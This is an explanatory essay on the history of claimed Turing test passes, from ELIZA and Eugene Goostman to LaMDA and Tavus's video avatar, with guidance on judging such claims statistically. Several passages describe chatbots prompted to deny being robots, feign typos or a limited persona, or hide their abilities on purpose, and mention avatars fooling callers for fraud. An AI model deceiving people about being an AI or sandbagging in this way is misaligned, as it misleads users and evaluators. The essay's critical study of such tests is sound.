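The earliest program described as having passed is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT and published in 1966. It searched each sentence for a keyword and applied a rule attached to that word. If a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA swapped the pronouns and replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here." If it found no keyword, it typed a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

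ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats," she assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. A program can play that role without any knowledge of the world, because the user reads meaning into its replies.

ELIZA's reputation for passing the Turing test comes from anecdotes about its users. Nobody appointed judges, set a time limit or included a human for comparison. Weizenbaum reported only that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, which he called a striking form of Turing's test. The Conversation calls ELIZA arguably the first program to pass, on the grounds that Weizenbaum's secretary thought she was typing to him. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, however, Weizenbaum wrote that she had watched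 him work on the program for months and knew what it was, but still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

If his version is right, she would have identified ELIZA as a machine in any Turing test, yet she confided in it anyway. People now use the term "ELIZA effect" for this readiness to credit a program with understanding. A judge prone to it helps the machine by finding sense in vague replies.

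### PARRY and the psychiatrists

PARRY, a program written by the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, imitated a man with paranoid delusions. Its numerical levels of fear, anger and mistrust rose and fell with what the interviewer typed. In 1972 psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype and rated how paranoid each seemed. Colby's team then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked which came from the program. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) counts this as the first Turing-like test of a chatbot and notes that the readers found it difficult. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

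This was a success for Colby, who wanted to know whether his model of paranoia behaved like paranoid people. It was a poor test of anything broader, because the readers couldn't ask their own questions and the humans they had for comparison were also suspicious, evasive and apt to change the subject. A program that keeps losing track of the conversation looks much worse when compared with a talkative person who isn't paranoid. According to The Conversation, programs fool people more easily when they imitate someone whose knowledge or range of behaviour is limited.

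Rudeness can also make a program seem human. Mark Humphrys wrote a program called MGonz that insulted people, and in 1989 a stranger argued with it online for nearly an hour and a half. Shah and Warwick (2010) quote Humphrys as saying that the Turing test has been passed but "so what," and that MGonz has "no AI."

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, started an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. At first the judges questioned one witness at a time, under rules that Temtsin and colleagues describe as much narrower than Turing's. Each witness chose a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it. The judges also ranked the witnesses by how human they seemed, instead of identifying each one as human or machine.

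Shah (2016) notes in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* that a program achieved a 50% deception rate in that first contest. The program, PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so a judge had little reason to mark it down for talking nonsense.

Judges also mistook people for machines. One human witness in 1991 was an expert on Shakespeare. Three judges decided she was a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about him. Contest organisers call this mistake the confederate effect, because they call the human witnesses confederates. The judges at the January 2000 contest made it ten times.

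The organisers made the top prizes harder to win, partly because some chatbots were getting better at the contest without showing any ability to think. From 1994 a program could earn a silver medal and $25,000 by convincing half the jury. The gold medal, worth $100,000, required a "Total Turing Test," which only a machine with a robotic body could attempt. Nobody ever won either medal, although PC Therapist had convinced half the jury when the contest still limited topics. The bronze medal went each year to the most humanlike program, however bad it was, so newspapers always had a winner to report. Marvin Minsky disliked the contest so much that in 1995 he offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop it.

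### Cleverbot

Cleverbot, by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, replies to people with things that other people have typed to it. In 2011 it took part in a festival event in Guwahati, India. According to press reports at the time, 30 volunteers each typed for four minutes with a hidden partner. Half had a human partner and half had Cleverbot. The volunteers and an audience watching on large screens then voted on how human the partners seemed. Shah records Carpenter's claim that Cleverbot was rated 59.3% human after 1,334 votes.

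The test was smaller than the number of votes suggests, because all the votes concerned the same few short conversations and most voters couldn't ask questions. The real people scored 63.3%, only slightly higher than Cleverbot, which gives Carpenter's claim some support. But such a low score for real people means that voters hadn't learned much about either the people or Cleverbot.

Three years later, Cleverbot entered a three-party test in London in which 30 judges asked their own questions. Twenty-eight of them identified it as a machine.

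### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

The University of Reading held the London event, which made a different program famous, at the Royal Society on 6 and 7 June 2014. The second day was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Five programs, 30 judges and 30 human witnesses took part in 150 three-party games. Warwick and Shah (2015), who organised the event, explain in *Can machines think?* that each judge played five five-minute games, with a different program and a different person each time.

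The judges had varied backgrounds. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (Shah, 2014) lists computer scientists, mathematicians, students, journalists, a vet and a member of the House of Lords among the participants. One judge was the actor Robert Llewellyn, who played a robot in the comedy series *Red Dwarf*.

The organisers told the judges that each pair consisted of one human and one machine. They also asked the judges to be courteous and warned that some of the human witnesses might be children. This warning made a 13-year-old witness much more believable.

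Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues began developing the program Eugene Goostman in 2001. They presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, writing in his second language. In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), Veselov explains that Eugene could claim to know anything, while his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything."

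The organisers told the human witnesses to be themselves and to keep their identities private, and offered them no reward for being convincing. In Turing's game the woman does her best to help the judge, but some of the human witnesses in London did very little to help. One teenage boy answered "What do you think?" when a judge asked whether he was a computer.

Ten of the 30 judges (33%) failed to identify Eugene as a machine. The next best program, Elbot, fooled eight. Kevin Warwick announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time and said the milestone would "go down in history as one of the most exciting." The announcement counted anything over 30% as a pass. It also called Eugene a "supercomputer" until the university corrected this to "computer programme." The organisers held back the transcripts for academic papers, so readers of the announcement in June 2014 couldn't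 check what the judges had seen.

### Ten short conversations

Warwick and Shah published the ten conversations in 2015, along with the verdicts, and these don't quite support the original announcement. Reading had said that Eugene convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. In fact six judges marked it as human and four marked it as "unsure," an option that Turing's game doesn't have. The full set of verdicts looks like this:

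| Verdict on Eugene | Verdict on the human witness | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Machine | 2 |
| Human | Human | 4 |
| Unsure | Machine | 1 |
| Unsure | Unsure | 1 |
| Unsure | Human | 2 |
| Machine | Machine | 2 |
| Machine | Unsure | 1 |
| Machine | Human | 17 |

Only two judges labelled Eugene human and the real person a machine. Four judged both witnesses human, although the organisers had told them that one was a machine. If every judge had been forced to choose, three would presumably have picked Eugene as the human and 20 the real person. The other seven gave both witnesses the same verdict. Eugene's win rate would be about 22% if those seven were split evenly and 33% if it won them all, so in either case the judges as a group could tell it from a person.

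Warwick and Shah defend counting the unsure judges on the grounds that Turing predicted how often judges would make "the right identification," and a judge who can't decide hasn't made one. They add that they could have claimed 43% by including three judges who spotted Eugene but misjudged or doubted the human, but chose the stricter figure. Their reading of Turing's sentence is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the announcement, because a judge who is unsure about Eugene isn't convinced that it is human.

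The conversations had little substance. The ten judges sent Eugene four to nine messages each, and three of them talked partly about the weather. Eugene asked all ten judges where they lived or came from. Each judge met Eugene only once, so none could notice that it always asked this.

Eugene's answers were often bad. When one judge typed "greeting!", Eugene replied, "Calm down, please," and the judge ended up unsure. Another judge marked Eugene as an adult man even though, when asked for its favourite Jim Carrey film, it said that Carrey was a robot.

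Warwick and Shah think Eugene did well because it had a character, made occasional spelling mistakes and kept asking questions, which let it take control of the conversation. It was often less successful in games where the judge stayed in charge. They also found the human side of several conversations dull. They call it "quite a feather in its cap" that one judge who took Eugene for a person was an expert on robotics.

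The organisers also reject the criticism that the persona won sympathy and excused poor English. They say that Eugene never reveals who it is supposed to be in most of the ten conversations, and indeed only four mention Ukraine or say that Eugene is a young boy. But four of the six judges who called Eugene human wrote that it was not a native speaker, so they were evidently making allowances for its English whether or not it had revealed its persona.

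### The objections

Kurzweil tested Eugene himself. When he asked for two plus two, Eugene called him a robot but gave the answer. He then asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. Eugene replied, "Not too many," and said that it had forgotten the exact number. It repeated this reply word for word when he asked about three boxes with two marbles in each. It could name the capital of the United States, but when Kurzweil mentioned the capital of the country that built the Great Wall, it asked him to say more about "Capital." After he told it where he lived, it complained twice that he hadn't.

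Kurzweil said that he had seen better chatbots and that a five-minute chat was very likely to fool naive judges. Shah answered another critic, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, by saying that Harnad had never faced Eugene and a human side by side. Neither had Kurzweil, who knew that he was talking to a program, so his transcript doesn't show how often ordinary judges would have been fooled. But any judge at the Royal Society could have asked a question about marbles, which works just as well on a witness who might be human.

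According to Temtsin and colleagues, Jack Copeland objected to the standard, replying that the organisers had mistaken a prediction for a scoring rule and that the persona may have made the jury more tolerant. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, also disputed the claim. But Knibbs, in *Ray Kurzweil is still waiting for a computer*, thought it "not an out-and-out lie" to say that Eugene had passed, because Turing never laid down rules.

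In response to these objections, the organisers agreed that longer games would make a stronger test, but said that Turing had specified five minutes. They had chosen the three-party format because their earlier work had found it harder for machines. John Barnden, a professor at Birmingham who had once headed the British AI society, had independently checked the scores. The organisers were more modest in a later interview with Cambridge University Press, where they answered a question with "No, not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged" before discussing what the 2014 event had achieved.

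Eugene had also taken the test before, scoring 25% in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012, according to Shah. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* also mentions earlier attempts by Eugene's developers. Warwick and Shah see steady improvement in the best machines over these years, and Veselov said his team had improved how Eugene managed a conversation. But repeated attempts also gave Eugene more chances to pass by luck.

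### LaMDA

Blake Lemoine made a different kind of claim in 2022, that LaMDA was sentient. He had been checking the model at Google for prejudiced and hateful language. In June the *Washington Post* reported his claim, and he published a transcript he had edited together from several conversations.

In the transcript, Lemoine says he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA's reply is yes, and another reply compares being switched off to death. Google said that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence didn't support them. The company later dismissed him.

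Lemoine assumed in his question that the model was sentient. A language model produces a likely continuation of a conversation, and agreement is a likely continuation of such a question. Soon afterwards the researcher Janelle Shane asked GPT-3 similar questions about being a squirrel, and it described what being a squirrel was like.

None of this was a Turing test, because Lemoine knew he was talking to a machine and didn't compare its answers with a person's. His claim was about the machine's feelings, which a pass wouldn't settle. Like Weizenbaum's secretary, he responded to a program as he might to a person without mistaking it for one. Newspapers still connected the episode with the Turing test. The *Post*'s Will Oremus wrote that Google's AI had passed a famous test and shown that the test was broken. Temtsin and colleagues cite him for the more useful idea that the imitation game can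 serve as a "red flag" when a machine becomes able to deceive people.

### Tavus and the "video Turing test"

On 1 October 2026 Tavus, a San Francisco company that sells AI video avatars, announced a system that holds live video calls, watching and listening to the caller while generating its own face, voice and gestures. Tavus' *Griffin* calls it "the first model to pass the real-time, video Turing test," because 48% of participants thought they had talked with a real human.

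DeepTech深科技's *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives the fullest account of the method. Tavus recruited people through an independent research platform and told them they would have a one-minute video call with another participant about what they were most looking forward to that year. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about their partner. Only the last question was about whether they had thought their partner might not be a real person. Of the 54 people who talked to Griffin-Lite, the preview version, 26 took it for a human. Most of those who became suspicious did so within the first 20 seconds.

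These people weren't judges in Turing's sense, because they didn't know during the call that there was anything to judge. Tavus had told them to expect a person, and a minute of small talk gave them little reason to question that. The closing question may have had the opposite effect, since it could make someone doubt a partner who had seemed normal.

Tavus could have measured both effects by giving some participants a call with a real stranger, but it didn't. If 95% of people would have accepted a real stranger as human under the same conditions, Griffin-Lite's 48% is far below the human rate. If the closing question would have made a third of them doubt even a real stranger, 48% is much closer to it.

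The comparison with Tavus's previous system is better evidence. Under the same procedure, that system convinced only one person out of 41, while the new one convinced 26 out of 54. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference, so the new system almost certainly does seem more human than the old one. The old system's result also makes Tavus's earlier boast seem odd. In September 2026 the company had claimed that no AI had come nearer to passing a face-to-face Turing test than Phoenix-4.5, the model that drew the old system's faces.

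The closest thing to an outside assessment is a benchmark by the chipmaker Nvidia, which uses language models to score how systems behave in recorded video conversations. Griffin-Lite scored 3.83 out of 5 for its own behaviour, against 3.92 for real people and 2.80 for the next best system. It typically took about 1.9 seconds to respond, roughly twice as long as a person. The scores support the claim that it converses more naturally than its rivals, but nobody in the benchmark had to decide whether it was human.

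No independent team has repeated the experiment with callers. Alvy (2026), in *Griffin, la IA que vuelve a poner el test de Turing*, was impressed by the demonstration, but wanted a neutral team to examine the full method and complete recordings before anyone called it an experiment. Neely (2026), in *Tavus and face-to-face AI*, points out that a company reporting how often its own product fools people is not running a controlled test. He still thinks a video call no longer proves that you are talking to a person. That conclusion is sensible even from weak evidence, because a fraudster doesn't need to pass a Turing test if he can fool one caller in five for a minute.

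Other outlets were less careful. 上观新闻's headline, *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), states as fact that AI has passed a video Turing test for the first time. In *新AI模型Griffin-Lite在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, 杨 (2026) explains that a machine passes if a considerable proportion of people briefly take it for human, and calls this stricter than a text test. Faces and voices do give a machine more to get wrong. But in Turing's 1952 version, where a "considerable proportion" of the jury also had to be fooled, the jury knew that the witness might be a machine.

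Tavus has so far limited Griffin-Lite to a small group of testers. It says the qualities that make the system seem natural could easily mislead people, and it is working on a way to make the system disclose that it is an AI.

### What the cases have in common

If the reported figures measured how humanlike the machines were, they should have risen over the years.

| Case | Who decided | Reported result |
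| --- | --- | --- |
| PARRY, 1972 | Psychiatrists reading transcripts | Right about half the time |
| PC Therapist, 1991 | Loebner judges, limited to one topic | 50% fooled |
| Cleverbot, 2011 | Volunteers and an audience | "59.3% human" |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | Judges in five-minute three-party games | 33% failed to identify it |
| Griffin-Lite, 2026 | People who expected a human partner | 48% fooled |

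A program that talked whimsical nonsense in 1991 did about as well as a system that can hold a live video call did in 2026. The tests were so different that the two results are almost no help in judging which machine is better. Different tests also explain Cleverbot's fall from 59.3% to 7% in three years, since the program is very unlikely to have become that much worse.

Most of these programs also played a character that excused their poor answers. A therapist needn't volunteer information, a paranoid patient may refuse to answer, and a foreign schoolboy can misunderstand the question. Griffin-Lite didn't have this excuse, but it had less need of one because nobody was trying to expose it.

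Eugene's case is the most instructive because the basic design was sound. Each judge questioned two witnesses, knowing that one was a human and the other a machine, and an outsider checked the scores. The judges still learned little because they made polite small talk with both witnesses. They asked about the weather and the witness's weekend, and most of them moved on when they got a silly answer.

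## How to tell a credible report from a weak one

To judge a report of a new pass, a reader can ask whether the headline would have been much the same if the machine had been easy to tell from a person. If so, the report is weak, even if the test's basic design is sound.

### A human to compare with

A machine's score means little until we know how real people score under the same conditions. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, reports that judges at the 1991 Loebner contest ranked the two real people above all six programs on average. The winning program, PC Therapist, had still fooled half the judges in the same conversations, so that figure alone would have made it seem close to passing.

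The human witnesses also have to want the judge to recognise them as human. A witness who gives bored, one-word answers makes the machine seem more human by comparison. Organisers can discourage this by paying human witnesses a bonus whenever the judge identifies them correctly.

### Judges who try to catch the machine

The 1991 organisers hired their judges through a newspaper job advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability. They banned "trickery or guile" and required judges to respond as they would to another person. At the press conference afterwards, Shieber, who had been a referee, asked Joseph Weintraub, who wrote the winning program, how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this was against the rules. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which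 the rules also prohibited.

When the other speakers in a 1952 broadcast asked Turing what a judge could ask, he answered "Anything." According to IEEE Spectrum, he added that the questions needn't really be questions, any more than they are in a law court. For example, a barrister may ask "Are you quite sure about that?" without seeking information.

Judges also need an incentive to judge carefully. If they earn the same fee whatever they decide, some will chat for five minutes and answer at random. A bonus for each correct verdict is a cheap remedy.

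Judges also need enough time. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, they could take as long as they liked, and only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Games against the machine averaged 14 minutes, and games between a man and a woman averaged 24. The researchers suggest allowing about 44 minutes per game so that hardly anyone runs out of time. They didn't find that longer games made judges more accurate, but their data could hardly have shown it. The judges made only one mistake about the machine, and a judge who spots it at once has no reason to keep going.

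The number of questions the machine had to answer is more informative than how many minutes the test lasted, because a machine can use up much of a short test by sending long replies.

### When judges do no better than chance

"Judges could not tell the machine from a human" usually means that their verdicts were statistically consistent with guessing. A good machine is one possible explanation, but Hayes and Ford's statistical objection implies that there are others. There may have been too few games, or the judges may have been careless.

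Suppose judges who pay attention catch a machine 80% of the time, but half the judges don't pay attention and guess. Overall, the judges will be right about 65% of the time, or in 26 games out of 40, which narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level. The organisers can then truthfully report that their judges did not do significantly better than chance, even though the judges who paid attention usually caught the machine.

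A manipulation check helps separate these explanations. The researchers add a machine that competent judges should catch, and if the judges miss that one too, they are probably at fault. UC San Diego's team used ELIZA, which judges picked over the real person in 23% of games. The judges were clearly not all guessing, but 23% is rather high for a program from the 1960s. A guess is wrong half the time, so guessing in 46% of games would account for all of those mistakes. The real share of guesses is probably lower, since some judges may have found ELIZA convincing.

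ELIZA is also an easy check, because judges who can spot it might still miss the subtler faults of a fluent machine. The same team included GPT-4o, a language model, without a persona prompt, and judges picked it as the human only 21% of the time. This is more reassuring because it shows they could detect a modern model.

When judges guess, every score moves toward 50%. Careless judges can therefore make a bad machine appear to match people, but they can't give it a 73% win rate like GPT-4.5's.

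The time judges spend can also be evidence that they were trying. In the man-woman games in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, judges were right in 16 of 37, slightly worse than guessing. They averaged 24 minutes a game, so carelessness seems an unlikely explanation. The small number of games is a bigger problem. The researchers' 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from 28% to 59%, so the judges may have had a modest ability to spot the man, or the men may have reliably misled them.

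### How to work out a margin of error

A 95% interval shows roughly how far luck alone could have moved a result. If people repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A calculator is enough:

1. Add 2 to the number of judges fooled and 4 to the total number of judges. (This corrects for small samples.)
2. Divide the new number fooled by the new total, *n*, to get a proportion, *p*.
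3. Work out *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* and take the square root.
4. Multiply by 1.96. This is the margin of error, which you add to *p* and subtract from it.

Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges, by the organisers' count. The adjusted count is 12 out of 34, so *p* is 0.353. The square root is 0.082 and the margin is 0.161, which gives an interval of about 19% to 51%. For Tavus's video system, 26 of 54 people took it for a human. The adjusted *p* is 28 ÷ 58, or 0.483, and the margin is 0.129, so the interval is about 35% to 61%.

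Goostman's interval is so wide that the program might fool half of all judges or far fewer than Turing forecast. With only 30 judges, it would have had to fool at least 14 for the whole interval to lie above 30%.

For results near 50%, the margin of error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of games. A hundred games give a margin of 10 percentage points, 400 give 5, and 1,000 give about 3.

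The calculation accounts only for chance. Tavus's interval doesn't reflect the fact that its participants didn't know they were judging anything, and adding more participants wouldn't fix that. The formula also works only if the verdicts are independent. If ten judges play ten games each, one gullible judge contributes ten verdicts, and the true margin is wider than the calculated one.

Small tests are less of a problem when the machine does badly. *A Rigorous Turing Test* criticises, among other things, the size of an earlier experiment in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. Ten games could never show that a machine passes, but judges who were guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time, so these judges could almost certainly tell ChatGPT-4 from a human. The experimenter did make a mistake in concluding that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing,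 because that figure is the probability that guessing judges would be right in exactly nine of ten games.

### Rules, transcripts and organisers

Organisers should say before the first game what will count as a pass, how they will treat undecided judges and which games they will throw out. Without such rules, they can decide how to count after seeing the verdicts. The 30 verdicts on Goostman, for example, could yield 20%, 33% or 43%, depending on which of the doubtful ones counted.

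Careful researchers also discard games. *A Rigorous Turing Test* registered its plan in advance and later dropped 10 of its 84 games, two because of server trouble and eight because participants had misunderstood their roles. Those are reasonable grounds, but an organiser who made such decisions after seeing the verdicts could easily find reasons to drop games with unwelcome results.

The 1991 contest shows how last-minute changes can distort a result. Computers failed on the day, so two of the four human witnesses had to drop out. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven to meet press deadlines. They had already told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, and now exactly two were. A judge who mistook one of those two for a machine therefore had to call a program human to follow the instructions. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied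 that this could have forced only two of the eight mistakes.

Published transcripts let outsiders see whether the judges asked anything difficult. In 1991, a judge complained to the winning program, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?" The program repeated most of the complaint in garbled form and ended a question with "aren't i?" Someone who read only that the program had fooled half the judges would not know it gave answers like this. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, a two-party experiment, came with the full transcripts of its replication, so readers can decide for themselves whether the title is fair.

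A company that tests its own product has an obvious stake in the result, but organisers with no product can have a less visible one. The distinguished 1991 prize committee, which included Weizenbaum and the philosopher Willard Quine, had no program to promote. But Hugh Loebner, who funded the prize, required a contest and a winner every year. The committee realised early on that no program had any chance at Turing's own game, so, as Shieber tells it, it narrowed the rules to give the programs "a fighting chance." It helps to ask what the organisers needed to happen, as well as who paid them.

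When neutral organisers are hard to find, two opposed ones may work just as well, because each will watch for tricks that favour the other. Kapor and Kurzweil arranged their bet this way.

### The Long Bet's rules

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the best-known strict protocol:

- **Committee.** Three people run the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, hold two of the seats and together choose a third member with a middle position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses.
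- **Judges and witnesses.** The committee picks three judges and three human witnesses, whom the rules call "foils." The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.
- **Interviews.** Each judge questions the computer and all three foils by text message, for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total.
- **Honesty.** The computer and the foils all try to seem human, and any of them may invent a past.
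- **Verdicts.** Each judge labels each of the four as human or machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
- **Ranking.** Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two or more of the foils.

The computer has to meet both the verdict condition and the ranking condition by the end of 2029. The judges and foils must be humans as people understood the term in 2001, with no help from machine intelligence. This seems to rule out consulting a chatbot during an interview. Kurzweil can request a test before 2029 if he finds the money, but the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two early tests.

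Two hours with each witness allows time for far more hard questions than five minutes does. The rules are public and more than twenty years old, but they don't include a manipulation check, a bonus for correct verdicts or the publication of transcripts. The committee could add these when it writes the detailed procedures.

The bet's main weakness is that its result depends on only three judges. Suppose a machine has a 30% chance of fooling each of them. It will fool exactly two of them 18.9% of the time (3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) and all three 2.7% of the time, so it will meet the verdict condition in about 22% of trials. A 30% chance is poor in this format, because a judge who knows that one of the four candidates is a machine and picks at random will miss it 75% of the time.

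The rules require at least three trials per session but don't say how to combine them, which matters a great deal. This table covers the verdict condition alone and assumes that the judges decide independently:

| Chance of fooling each judge | Fools two of three in one trial | Does so at least once in three trials | Does so in all three trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 22% | 52% | 1% |
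| 50% | 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 75% | 84% | over 99% | 60% |

If one successful trial is enough, the weak machine has about an even chance of winning the bet for Kurzweil. If three are required, a machine that nobody can tell from a human fails 40% of the time.

The ranking condition will prevent some lucky passes, but it will also fail some good machines. If judges can't tell the four apart, and so rank them at random and call the lowest-ranked one the machine, the computer meets both conditions in only 56% of trials. A single trial would therefore reject a perfect imitation 44% of the time.

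Counting the verdicts from all three trials together would work much better. If the committee required the computer to fool six of nine judges, the poor machine would pass less than 3% of the time, and the one that judges can't identify would pass 83% of the time. The general rules don't specify how to combine trials, so the committee could probably adopt this requirement before the test begins.

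### Should the judges be experts?

The Long Bet leaves the choice of judges to the committee's "best judgment," whereas Turing's 1952 remark ruled out experts on machines. Gonçalves thinks that, besides avoiding experts' bias, Turing was challenging critics who felt sure of human superiority, and that a blind test with an ordinary person was a lighthearted way to do it. *A Rigorous Turing Test* followed the remark and kept anyone from computer science or philosophy out of its games with the machine.

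The argument for using expert judges is that they catch machines that other people miss. Shieber writes that computer experts could readily tell the 1991 programs from the people. If a knowledgeable judge could have exposed a machine in two minutes, its pass is poor evidence that it is humanlike beyond the surface.

Experts know about quirks of language models that have little to do with general ability. They might ask a model to count the words in its own sentence, because some models are oddly bad at this. A wrong answer would expose the model, but we would learn very little about whether it could do an accountant's job.

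Turing's remark allows a wider choice of judges than people tend to assume, because it excludes knowledge of machines but not skill at asking questions. Detectives, barristers and experienced interviewers are good at catching people pretending to be something they aren't, and most have no experience building chatbots. Shared background may also help. UC San Diego's undergraduates did slightly better than its online participants, possibly because they could ask the other witness about campus life.

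Tests should probably use both ordinary people and experts as judges and report their results separately. A machine that fools only ordinary people can deceive strangers online, which matters for fraud but is weaker evidence of how capable the machine is. It is much more impressive if experts also fail to catch the machine after hours of trying.

### Is a persona fair play?

Turing said that the machine would be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more ..." A persona gives the machine an age, a home town and a way of typing, which every human witness already has. Without a persona prompt, a language model tends to answer like a helpful assistant, so a test that banned personas would mostly measure whether judges can recognise an assistant. *A Rigorous Turing Test* criticises other researchers' personas, but it also used one. Its prompt included instructions to be a student at the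 University of Canterbury, to deny being a robot and to make frequent grammatical errors.

The objection to letting a program play a character is that some characters excuse bad answers, a strategy Shieber calls "PARRY's finesse." Weizenbaum mocked it by announcing a simulated patient that never responded and ran on a typewriter with no computer attached. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) raises the same objection to chatbots that pose as non-native speakers so that judges might excuse their errors, and proposes a modified test to discourage such deception.

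*A Rigorous Turing Test* identifies a similar trick in the two-party experiment with GPT-4, whose prompt described someone young and sassy who was "not very knowledgeable" and "pretty bad at math." The comparison with Goostman is only partly fair, because Goostman's age and poor English covered for things the program couldn't do. A language model may need a persona to hide how much it knows, as Turing's imaginary machine did when it got a sum wrong on purpose. Readers can tell these cases apart if someone asks the machine the judges' questions again without the persona. Good answers would show that the persona had been hiding the machine's abilities rather than covering for its limits.

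Organisers could also match the human witness to the character, so that a machine playing a Ukrainian schoolboy competes against real Ukrainian schoolboys writing in English. This would make the contest fair, because judges would make the same allowances for both. But it would still test only a narrow range of conversation, as PARRY's success against real paranoid patients showed. In IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot accepts the foreign persona as within the rules but still says that Goostman did not pass.

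### A checklist for new claims

The headline figure is nearly meaningless if nobody compared the machine with real people, or if the judges didn't know they were judging. The other faults in this table are less serious, but each makes a report less credible.

| Question | Credible report | Weak report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the same judges question real people? | Yes, side by side, and the people tried to win | No, or the people had no reason to try |
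| Did the judges try to catch the machine? | They could ask anything and earned more for being right | They made small talk or had to keep to a topic |
| How many questions did the machine answer? | Dozens | Fewer than ten |
| Could the judges catch a weaker machine? | Yes, nearly always | Nobody checked |
| How large is the margin of error? | 5 points or less | 15 points or more |
| What did the persona do? | Gave the machine a style | Excused bad answers |
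| When did the organisers set the pass mark? | Before the first game | After seeing the verdicts |
| Can outsiders read the conversations? | All of them | A few excerpts, or none |
| What did the organisers need? | An answer, whichever way it went | A pass |

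## The controlled experiments in which language models passed

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers tested language models under conditions that came steadily closer to those needed for a credible report. The first big test had far more players than any before it, but researchers had very little control over what the players did.

### Human or Not

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models, put a guessing game online in 2023. Players chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. Jannai, Meron and colleagues report in *Human or Not?* (2023) that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month. Messages could have at most 100 characters and players had 20 seconds to write each one, so each side usually sent only four or five.

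The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. Each had a persona with a name, a job and a home town, and some also had the day's local news and weather. "Maria", a production worker from Rio de Janeiro, was witty, made spelling mistakes and refused to answer factual questions. Some bots left the chat if a player was offensive.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time about people and 60% of the time about bots. They therefore judged real people to be human 73% of the time and bots to be human 40% of the time, so as a group they could tell the difference. With around ten million games, that gap is not due to luck. If impressions follow the same bell curves as in the example of the trusting and suspicious judges, the bots would win about 27% of the time in a three-party test.

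The game also had no separate judges and witnesses, since both players filled both roles. Some people pretended to be bots for fun, and "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases that humans typed. The game had no manipulation check either, so nobody knows how many players were paying attention.

The large number of conversations is more useful for showing what misled people. In 26,000 conversations where a player remarked on spelling, players caught the bot only 55% of the time. They caught foul-mouthed bots 52% of the time. They did better, at 65%, when they asked for something AI models usually refuse to do. Many players evidently took typos and rudeness as signs of a human, but a developer can get both from a language model by asking for them.

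### Why 54% was not enough

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen then ran a two-party test on a public website, with separate roles, a five-minute limit and ELIZA for comparison. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports the results of 4,730 games using dozens of combinations of models, prompts and settings. Judges called GPT-4 human in 6% to 50% of games, depending mostly on the prompt. The best prompt described a sassy young person who typed too fast to spell properly. With that prompt, judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7% of 855 games, compared with 66% for real people.

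Jones and Bergen called this result ambiguous. Their volunteers had no incentive to try hard, and some human witnesses pretended to be machines. So they ran a more careful version in 2024, with 500 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They assigned roles at random and collected about 100 games for each kind of witness.

| Witness | Judges said "human" | Equivalent three-party win rate |
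| --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 67% | |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 38% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 20% |

The middle column comes from *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. The last column is a rough conversion using the same bell curves. ELIZA's later three-party score of 23% suggests the conversion isn't far off.

The paper's title overstates its results. The researchers had decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass if its score was statistically consistent with 50% and ELIZA's was clearly lower. The results met both conditions. But 50% is the wrong comparison when the judge sees only one witness. Judges who couldn't distinguish GPT-4 from a person would have called it human as often as they called people human, which was 67% of the time. GPT-4's 54% would have passed under this rule even if people had scored 90%, which would have meant that judges could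 easily tell the two apart.

The 13-point gap between people and GPT-4 is also hard to attribute to chance. With no real difference, a gap that large would appear less than 2% of the time. The researchers' interval for GPT-4, 44% to 63%, is entirely below the human score. But the judges were only slightly better than guessing, and would have been right about 57% of the time if they had judged equal numbers of people and GPT-4s.

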